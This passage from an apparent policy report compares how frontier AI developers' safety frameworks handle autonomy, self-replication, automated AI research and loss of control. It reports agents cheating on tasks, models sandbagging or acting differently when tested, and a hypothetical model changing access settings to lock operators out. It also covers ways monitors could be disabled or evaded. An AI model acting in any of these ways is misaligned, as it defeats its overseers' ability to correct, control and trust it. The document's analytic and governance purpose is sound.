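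The danger is that a company may reach other dangerous capabilities before it has tests and safeguards for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement. A flaw in one model could then pass to the next with nobody in a position to notice it.

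The ideal measure of the effect would be the present speed of AI progress divided by the speed it would have had without help from AI. Nobody can observe the second speed, so researchers compare the present with an earlier period and try to work out how much of the difference AI caused.

Developers' own figures vary widely. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures are self-reported. METR regards the poll results as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company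 by the same amount.

Both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose half of a project's time is human work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI speeds up the human work 12-fold and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

In November 2026, METR gave an outside estimate of how much progress in Anthropic's models had sped up. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers studied internal data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They found that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after allowing for other uncertainties,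 METR put the true speed-up at about 2 times, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If it means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR also thought the estimate could be too low for the future, because automating more research tasks might speed up progress further.

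METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is coherent, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important independent estimate of this risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

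At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and models mostly assist them. The speed-up is therefore closer to uplift than to autonomy, except that it helps AI researchers who mean no harm. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Its November task set suggests one obstacle. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study requires similar judgment, human researchers may remain a bottleneck for a while, even when models can do most of the coding. But the doubling of speed at Anthropic happened despite this weakness, so the pace of research can become a problem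 while people are still involved.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a model. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction and discuss it separately from malicious use. The AI Security Institute also separates it from misuse, describing it as a risk from models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways".

On the usual account, a catastrophe would begin with a model that has picked up an aim its developers did not intend. The model acts on that aim, avoids or disables whatever could stop it, and continues until the damage is irreversible. It might copy itself or sabotage its successor's training along the way, but it need not do either. For example, a chemical company might give a model administrator rights over a plant's control system, and during a ten-minute maintenance job the model might change the access settings so that the operators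 can't overrule it. That would be loss of control, even though only one copy of the model was running, the task was short and no AI research was involved.

A capability test could show that the model knows how to change the settings. Because no attacker is directing the model, the operators also need evidence of its propensity, meaning whether it would change them on its own.

Most of the tests described so far provide no such evidence. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues set out to measure ability rather than inclination, so when an agent refused a task, they replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue from there. They had to do this ten times in the phishing run. The method suited their purpose, since someone who stole the model could train the refusals away, but it removed the behaviour that someone studying propensity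 would want to see.

The AI Security Institute's replication results have a similar gap. The institute defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but its success rates measure how well models perform tasks set by testers. It reports no evidence so far of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

The institute has also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, hiding what it can do. Models can sandbag when testers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To see whether they do it unprompted, the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for reasoning about deliberate underperformance. The search found none, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

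This is reassuring up to a point. If a behaviour does not occur in 2,700 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 900 at 95% confidence. That bound assumes that the monitor would have caught every instance and that models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. The institute acknowledges that models may have been sandbagging in ways its monitors could not detect.

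Other evidence points the other way. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 investigation into whether models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. It quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways. 80,000 Hours suggests that this happens because training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. Cheating is much less serious than disabling a safety system, and it doesn't require any wish for power, but it means that models already act against the intentions of the people who set their tasks, without anyone telling them to.

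Propensity matters more as models become more capable. When agents could not create a Bitcoin wallet, evaluators could set propensity aside because an attempt at replication would have failed anyway. That argument has weakened as models have done better on time-horizon and replication tests, and METR's work has changed accordingly. METR (2025) aimed to regularly assess whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It planned to assess whole companies instead of single models, using real-world evidence and information from each company as well as capability tests. This broader approach makes sense because whether a model could misbehave without being caught also depends on who monitors it and what it can access.

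### Harm without an attacker

The earlier formula for misuse multiplied the number of attempts by the uplift and the harm per success. A comparable formula for a model's own actions is:

**Expected harm = runs × P(model attempts harm) × P(success) × harm per success**

A run is one occasion when someone puts the model to work, and P(success) is the chance that an attempt by the model succeeds. To use invented numbers, suppose a model completes 10 million runs and attempts something harmful in one in a million of them. If 1% of those attempts succeed and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000.

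| Part of the estimate | Misuse | A model's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attempts | People who want to cause harm | Ordinary runs in which the model attempts harm |
| Number of attempts | Attackers with access to the model | Runs × propensity |
| Chance of success | The increase over a baseline without the model | The whole probability |

The second formula doesn't include a human attacker, so the expected harm stays the same even if every user is well-meaning. There is also no baseline to dispute, because the model can't attempt anything in a world where it doesn't exist. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example of this reasoning, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models taking "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" was very low but not negligible.

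Propensity is the hardest term to estimate. In the example above, a rate of one in a million produced a thousand expected deaths. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, testers would need about three million runs without an attempt, and the runs would have to resemble real use. A developer may therefore gain more from studying why a model misbehaves, or from making attempts less likely to succeed, than from counting attempts in tests.

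The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to attempt harm may lead thousands to do so at once. A model that attempted harm only when it was likely to succeed would look harmless in tests, where it had little opportunity, but would cause much more harm than expected from the average figures once it had the opportunity.

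The other senses of autonomy affect different parts of this estimate. A model that can complete longer tasks has a better chance of succeeding. A model that can replicate adds runs that no developer started or can stop by closing an account. Automated AI research can raise any of the terms by producing more capable models sooner, but the formula does not capture its main danger, which is that a company may develop models faster than it can make them safe. Harm can then follow even though no person or model attempted it.

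## Where each developer's framework places autonomy

Developers disagree about which kinds of autonomy a framework should cover and what should happen when a model shows them. The table compares four frameworks on the four senses of autonomy. When a model reaches a "binding" threshold, the developer must add safeguards or at least assess the remaining risk. "Under study" means the developer names the risk and researches it but has not set a threshold.

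| Framework | Long tasks unaided | Autonomous replication | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Under study | Under study | Binding | Partly under study |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No threshold | No threshold | Binding | Binding, at a lower tier |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Checkpoint for further testing | No threshold | Binding | Covered through AI R&D |
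| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | No outcome of its own | No outcome of its own | Binding, as a route to loss of control | Binding |

Automated AI research is the only sense of autonomy with a binding threshold in all four frameworks. None of them has a binding threshold for autonomous replication, the ability that METR proposed testing for in 2023. A company may still test for an ability without setting a threshold for it. Google, for example, counts agency and tool use among the abilities it evaluates across all its domains. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since version 2.2.

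### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single category for autonomy, called "model autonomy". OpenAI rated models in each category at one of four levels, from Low to Critical. A single autonomy rating was hard to interpret because a model might be good at AI research but very bad at renting a server, or the reverse.

Version 2, from 15 April 2025, split the category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which OpenAI now regarded as "distinct aspects" of it. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while the other two became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature for tracking.

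OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its operational work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that they were still a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous models were. The loss was greater for autonomy, because replication and long-range autonomy no longer had any levels. OpenAI promised only to share summaries of its findings on those two capabilities where feasible.

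**Self-improvement.** A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is producing a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

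The lagging indicator would come very late, because a company that had kept up five times the 2024 pace for three months would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Only the leading indicator or the High threshold could provide a warning in time to prevent this.

At High, OpenAI lists only tighter security as a specific safeguard for self-improvement, although its general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment still applies. OpenAI sees this level mainly as a milestone by which it should have invested heavily in safety research and security. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

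Under OpenAI's definition, a model has long-range autonomy only if it can carry out enough steps to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it, including manipulating people where necessary. This is much narrower than the ordinary ability to finish long tasks. For example, a model would not qualify by spending a night moving a company's payroll onto new software.

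OpenAI lists a response to long-range autonomy even though it is a research category. If a model also has High or Critical capabilities in a tracked category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment. This is weaker than the commitments attached to tracked categories, because OpenAI calls the response "potential" and postpones deployment decisions until the research category matures.

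**Autonomous replication and adaptation.** OpenAI's threshold is again very high. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The model must do this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, so a model that spread by hacking would fall at least partly under cybersecurity. The threshold applies whether the model is instructed to act or does so on its own initiative.

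Larch, the hypothetical model that rented a server and started a copy of itself, would fall far short of this definition. If a model did meet it, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked category, so the company would be writing thresholds and safeguards after one of its models already had the ability.

The Preparedness Framework has no category called loss of control, although OpenAI's separate document for regulators does. Two of the framework's research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover part of this risk. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code meant to constrain the model. OpenAI defines both categories in terms of "ability and propensity", whereas it defines the self-improvement thresholds by what a model can do or has brought about. If OpenAI found sandbagging, it would either test in a way that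 overcame the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

OpenAI separates misuse from autonomy more clearly in its safeguards than in its categories. It has one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. It lists five claims that could support the conclusion that a misaligned model is safe to deploy:

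- The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to stop harm.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

The first claim gets harder to defend as models complete longer tasks. The second and third depend on a model's propensity (what it is inclined to do), which developers struggle to measure. Oversight and restricted access don't require that knowledge, and OpenAI now relies on them most heavily during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment.

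OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to designate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. It described its staged safety reviews again in November.

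OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its risk categories. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now runs automated classifiers on every token, a small unit of text that a model processes. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they require about 20% extra computing. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and since 7 August it has also monitored Astra whenever the model uses tools.

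OpenAI decides whether to monitor a training run based on the model's general capability, so it does not first have to show that the model can replicate or automate research. That seems sensible while tests for those abilities are immature, but it still depends on a good estimate of the model's capability. According to Constantin, the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

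### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has repeatedly reorganised how its framework treats autonomy. Version 1.0, from 17 May 2024, had an autonomy domain separate from AI R&D. The domain's only critical level described autonomous replication, in which a model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

Version 2.0, in February 2025, no longer had that domain. It introduced levels for a model's ability to reason about its own situation and get around oversight. Misalignment was still an exploratory domain in version 3.0 that September. In version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, Google merged it with machine learning R&D into one domain with three levels:

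| Level | What a model must do to reach it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Tracked (significant harm) |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Have been used to accelerate AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Critical (severe harm) |
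| ML R&D automation level 1 | Be able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Critical (severe harm) |

The threshold for the stealth level is cautious. A model reaches it if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk use inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

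But this level is in the lower tier, so it does not require a safety case. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. That judgment may rest on little evidence, because rare propensities are hard to rule out by testing.

Loss of control has no critical level of its own. A model that locked a chemical plant's operators out of the controls might reach the stealth level, but it would not reach the critical tier of this domain unless it could also accelerate or automate AI research. Google emphasises AI research because the ability to accelerate or automate it can make misalignment, misuse and wider social risks more severe.

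The acceleration level is unusual because it depends on what has already happened. Google says that for most risks it must allow for outsiders who work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. This avoids the gap between benchmarks and real work, but a model reaches the level only after progress has accelerated. To compensate, Google sets alert thresholds meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

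The word "any" makes the automation level ambiguous. A model might have to be able to automate every such team to reach it, or just one. The first reading is more natural, but it would leave a model that could replace nine out of ten teams below the threshold.

Google recommends stronger security for these critical levels than for misuse. On a scale from the research organisation RAND, it recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with an enhanced level 2 for its CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds. Someone who stole a model that could automate AI research might use it to develop much more dangerous ones. Google recommends only level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's working methods, which makes the weights alone less valuable. It may decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance if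 other developers protect similar models to the same level.

Google requires an acceptable level of remaining risk, supported by a safety case, before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, but not before it develops the model further. Google gives automating AI research as an example of high-risk internal use, so it would need the safety case before using the model to help develop a successor. OpenAI's rule at Critical is stricter as written because it also stops development.

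Replication is now only a side issue in Google's framework. The company notes that its security measures against theft also protect against a model copying out its own weights.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which were based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities, and the same safeguards applied in either case.

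Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, introduced separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI R&D. It replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it more thoroughly for AI R&D. Anthropic thus formally used the ability to do long tasks as an early sign of more dangerous capabilities.

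By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two AI R&D thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically increase the rate at which AI systems improve through scaling. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

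This is how the policy came to cover loss of control without giving it a separate threshold. The arrangement makes sense if a model capable of replacing a junior researcher is also the first one capable of serious sabotage. It works less well if a model could do damage before reaching that level, perhaps because a company had given it broad access to important systems.

Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and METR's index now lists version 3.4. The company's Risk Report has a section on automated R&D. Its 2025 sabotage report separately examined whether models might take harmful actions on their own, a question that does not depend on whether they can replace a researcher.

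### Meta

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Version 2 added loss of control, a term Meta uses only when people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. If a model locked engineers out overnight and they regained access by morning, the incident would not count as loss of control.

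Meta does not try to list the catastrophes that could follow from loss of control, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks, because it thinks many of them are impossible to foresee. Instead, the outcome to prevent is the failure of a control mechanism. Meta currently names two such mechanisms, evaluation before deployment and monitoring during operation, with two scenarios for each:

| Mechanism that fails | Scenario | Abilities Meta looks for |
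|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them | Doing AI researchers' work autonomously and consistently |
| Evaluation | Performance in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use | Recognising tests and adapting to them |
| Monitoring | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | Knowing how the monitoring works and interfering with it |
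| Monitoring | The model adapts its behaviour to evade its monitors | Knowing how the monitoring works and appearing to comply |

Meta argues that many paths to disaster involve the failure of one or more of the same mechanisms, so it can watch those mechanisms without predicting each path. This gives testers something concrete to look for. The approach also depends on Meta's openly stated assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended. Monitoring software often breaks for ordinary reasons, and most such failures hurt nobody. The approach works only if Meta can distinguish a lasting loss of oversight from a fault that someone will soon repair.

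The first scenario does not require a misaligned model. Suppose a company needs six weeks to evaluate a model and produces a new one every ten weeks. If AI doubles the speed of development, a new model arrives every five weeks, and the testers fall further behind with each one. A rival that can evaluate a model in three weeks could keep up with the same technology. Meta's threshold therefore depends on the company as well as the model, and the company could stay below it by testing faster or developing more slowly.

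Meta expects misuse to come mainly from models it has released, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind. This affects which risk level applies. A model is High risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could. Meta must reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deploying a High-risk model or further developing a Critical one. A model that outpaced Meta's ability to evaluate it would probably do so while Meta was using it to build other models, so on a literal reading of these definitions it could become Critical without being released.

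Meta also plans to assess propensity. It has promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, including accepting being shut down and not seeking power by coercion. Meta will test the model against the specification and publish the results. It will also regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally, and share summaries with the authorities "as appropriate".

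Meta's named outcomes do not include replication or the general ability to complete long tasks, though its cybersecurity category covers an AI system that completes cyberattacks end to end. Meta says other loss-of-control threats may be just as important but need more research before it can assess them rigorously.

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's February 2025 framework lists advanced autonomy as a domain alongside CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. The domain covers a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development. Like OpenAI's original category, it combines several abilities under one heading. It is also the clearest case of a company treating the ability to complete long tasks as a risk, whether or not the tasks are harmful.

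Amazon's framework, from the same month, has thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D. Only the AI R&D threshold concerns autonomy. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that would pose severe risks. Amazon's examples of those risks are faster development of CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods, so the threshold is also partly about misuse.

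xAI's framework, from August 2025, divided risks into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control it set a limit on propensity instead of capability: a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Few other companies have put a number on a tendency. But a model could lie 49% of the time and pass, and honesty on a benchmark says little about whether a model would disable a monitor.

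### What the placements have in common

Microsoft treats autonomy as one broad domain, as OpenAI did in 2023. Amazon limits it to AI research. Meta and xAI treat it as loss of control, though the first version of Meta's framework left it out. Google now combines AI research with loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic built their binding thresholds around AI research and attached some protection against misalignment to those thresholds or to other domains.

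OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all began with some form of replication in their thresholds, but all three had removed it by May 2025. AI research has moved in the opposite direction. The developers dropped replication just as models were getting much better at the component skills in the AI Security Institute's replication tests.

Even where developers agree on the subject, their thresholds can give different answers for the same model. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed provides a useful test, if one imagines the same doubling at each company:

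| Threshold | Would a doubling in speed cross it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Not by the speed indicator, which requires five times the 2024 pace |
| Google, ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Probably, if the company counts a doubling as "substantially" faster and AI caused it |
| Amazon, automated AI R&D | No, if people still direct the research |
| Meta, first loss-of-control scenario | Only if new capabilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them |

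The first answer is approximate because METR and OpenAI used different comparison periods. OpenAI's High threshold might also apply, but OpenAI defines it by comparing the model to a human assistant and does not give a speed. Google looks at progress directly instead, but does not define "substantially".

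## Autonomy inside the cyber and CBRN categories

Some frameworks also separate uplift from autonomy within a single domain. A cyber category, for example, may have one threshold for a model that helps an attacker and another for a model that carries out a whole attack. Autonomy here means completing a long attack unaided, and in most accounts a person has ordered the attack.

Developers have most often made this distinction in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The CBRN thresholds in the same frameworks mostly concern the help a model gives people.

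### Google's two cyber levels

The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, had two critical levels for cybersecurity. A model reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. It reached "cyber enablement level 1" if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Both biosecurity levels were about helping people, either amateurs developing known threats or experts developing new ones.

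Google said that people with limited expertise could already carry out cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, but that automation would make these attacks much cheaper and allow them to happen at scale. In the earlier formula for misuse, the enablement level mainly concerned U, while the autonomy level mainly concerned the number of attempts.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a criminal can manage 20 attacks a month and one in ten succeeds. An agent has the same success rate but lets her run 2,000 attacks a month. U is zero, yet successful attacks rise from 2 to 200 a month. A trial that measured only success per attempt would show no uplift.

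In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) renamed the enablement level "uplift" and defined both cyber levels by cost. A model reached the uplift level if it cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. It reached the autonomy level if it drastically reduced the cost of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations, and full automation was now only one example of how it might do so. Cheap tools that still needed a human operator could therefore have reached the autonomy level. The two levels now differed more in their targets than in whether a human was involved.

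| Version | Cyber | Biology or CBRN | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy, enablement | Enablement only (biology) | Acceleration, full automation |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Autonomy, uplift | Uplift only | Uplift, autonomy |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Uplift only | Uplift only | Acceleration, automation |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Uplift only | Uplift only, now with a lower tracked level | Acceleration, automation |

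Google dropped cyber autonomy in version 3.0. It gave no reason in the document, which lists the earlier versions without describing what changed. The closest to an explanation is in the company's announcement of that version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. They did not mention cyber autonomy, and neither does the change log in version 3.1. In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI observes more generally that Google could better justify the levels it has chosen.

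Google may have decided that attacks on poorly defended organisations were not severe enough. This inference fits the announcement, because the remaining cyber level requires "high impact" attacks and additional expected harm at severe scale. But the autonomy level was meant to address the scale of attacks. If automation led to 100,000 successful attacks that cost their victims $200,000 each, the total would be $20 billion, about the amount of harm that the Forum counts as severe. Google doesn't specify whether "high impact" describes each attack or the campaign as a whole, so it is unclear whether its current level would cover this case.

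Google set no tracked level for cyber in version 3.1, though it may add one later. The tracked tier would have been an obvious place for the old level, since "significant but not severe" seems to describe many automated attacks on small organisations.

Dropping one of the two cyber levels probably makes little practical difference. Both had the same recommended security in version 2.0, so the change did not weaken protection for models that reach the remaining level. The domain also still covers the "execution" of an attack. A model that can break into a power company on command gives its user a great deal of uplift, even if the user only gives the order. The framework is most likely to miss models that make small attacks cheap and plentiful without making large ones easier.

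Google did keep the distinction for AI research under different names. Its acceleration level roughly corresponds to uplift, and its automation level to autonomy. Google evidently still finds it useful in some domains to distinguish a model that helps people from one that replaces them.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, still separates uplift from autonomy in cybersecurity. It tests models from many developers against a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Its first report of results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), makes the distinction and cites Google for it. Version 1.5 did the same in February 2026, five months after Google had removed its autonomy level.

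*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the full report on version 1.5, describes uplift as collaboration in which a model lowers the technical barrier for an attacker. Under autonomy, the model is the main operator and carries out the attack from reconnaissance to the final objective. A "malicious user" is still involved, but their work is simpler. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, omits this user and defines autonomy risk as AI agents executing attacks autonomously. This definition would also cover an agent that attacked without instructions, which is a different risk.

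The laboratory tests uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It tests autonomy with PACEbench, a set of simulated networks where a model may have to pick out the vulnerable machine among harmless ones, chain several break-ins together or get past active defences.

Shanghai AI Lab also sets a separate warning line for each test. Lower safety scores mean more danger, and the line is 0.6 for the uplift test and 0.5 for the autonomy test. A model that scores below either line may enter a "yellow zone", where the lab recommends safeguards before deployment. All the models in the 2025 report scored above both lines.

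However, neither test includes a human attacker. In the capture-the-flag test, the model works alone on a computer equipped with hacking tools, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit the answer. The test therefore measures whether a model can complete a short piece of an attack. That is useful evidence about uplift, but the result may not match how much the model would help a person, who might supply the one step it keeps getting wrong or be unable to use what it produces. In practice, the laboratory's two tests differ mainly in how long and realistic the task is.

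In the 2025 results, most models solved only challenges that the fastest human team had solved in under 11 minutes. On PACEbench, no model completed an attack across two connected networks. A few broke into the first machine but failed to move on to the next, partly because they lost track of the overall goal. Models also did worse when the network contained harmless machines, even if they could exploit the vulnerable machine when it was alone.

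For version 1.5, the laboratory added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, for a total of 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.335 out of 1, and according to the web summary, no model completed a full multi-stage attack. The summary concludes that models had limited ability to attack autonomously but could still be powerful tools for human attackers.

These results quickly became outdated. The laboratory finished testing on 31 January 2026, and by September OpenAI had rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, under a threshold that describes attacks with little or no human help.

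The laboratory does not make this division for biology and chemistry. Version 1.5 updated five other risk areas but left this one unchanged from 2025. The laboratory had then assessed whether models increase the ability of "malicious individuals or groups" to create biological and chemical threats. It considered four kinds of attacker, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. The tests covered models' hazardous knowledge and their ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

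The 2025 report mentions autonomous biological research and models connected to specialised biological tools. It calls these critical areas for future work but excludes them "due to the absence of standardized benchmarks". It also says they could give attackers a different level of uplift. On this view, even a model that did biological research entirely by itself would matter because of the help it gave a person.

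### Autonomy within OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has no separate autonomy level for cybersecurity or biology. Instead, its Preparedness Framework includes autonomous work among the ways in which a model can reach the ordinary thresholds:

| Threshold | Condition about help to a person | Condition about autonomous work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | None of its own | Automates end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
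| Cyber, Critical | None of its own | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devises and executes novel attacks from only a high-level goal |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats | None |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | With tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" |

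In cybersecurity, autonomous work is enough to meet OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI worries that automation removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Google's abandoned level addressed the same concern, though OpenAI has better-defended targets in mind. In biology, autonomous work appears only at the Critical threshold. OpenAI thus expects, or at least allows for, a period in which models can help people make biological weapons but can't make them on their own.

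The two conditions for Critical in biology differ in the threats they cover. A model that helps an expert must contribute to a novel threat, whereas a model that works without human intervention can also qualify by producing a known threat, if it is regulated. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it makes sense. An expert could perhaps make a known agent anyway, so a model's help would add little, but a model that can make the agent unaided removes the need for an expert.

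The biological condition also depends on the tools available to the model. It applies to a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment", so the same model could fall below the threshold one year and above it the next because laboratory robots had improved. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, would miss the change.

### Why CBRN levels usually stop at uplift

Google has never explained why its CBRN domain lacks an autonomy level. Among the developers and testers discussed here, only the Shanghai laboratory explains why it leaves out autonomous biology, citing a lack of benchmarks. The other explanations are inferences from how the frameworks work.

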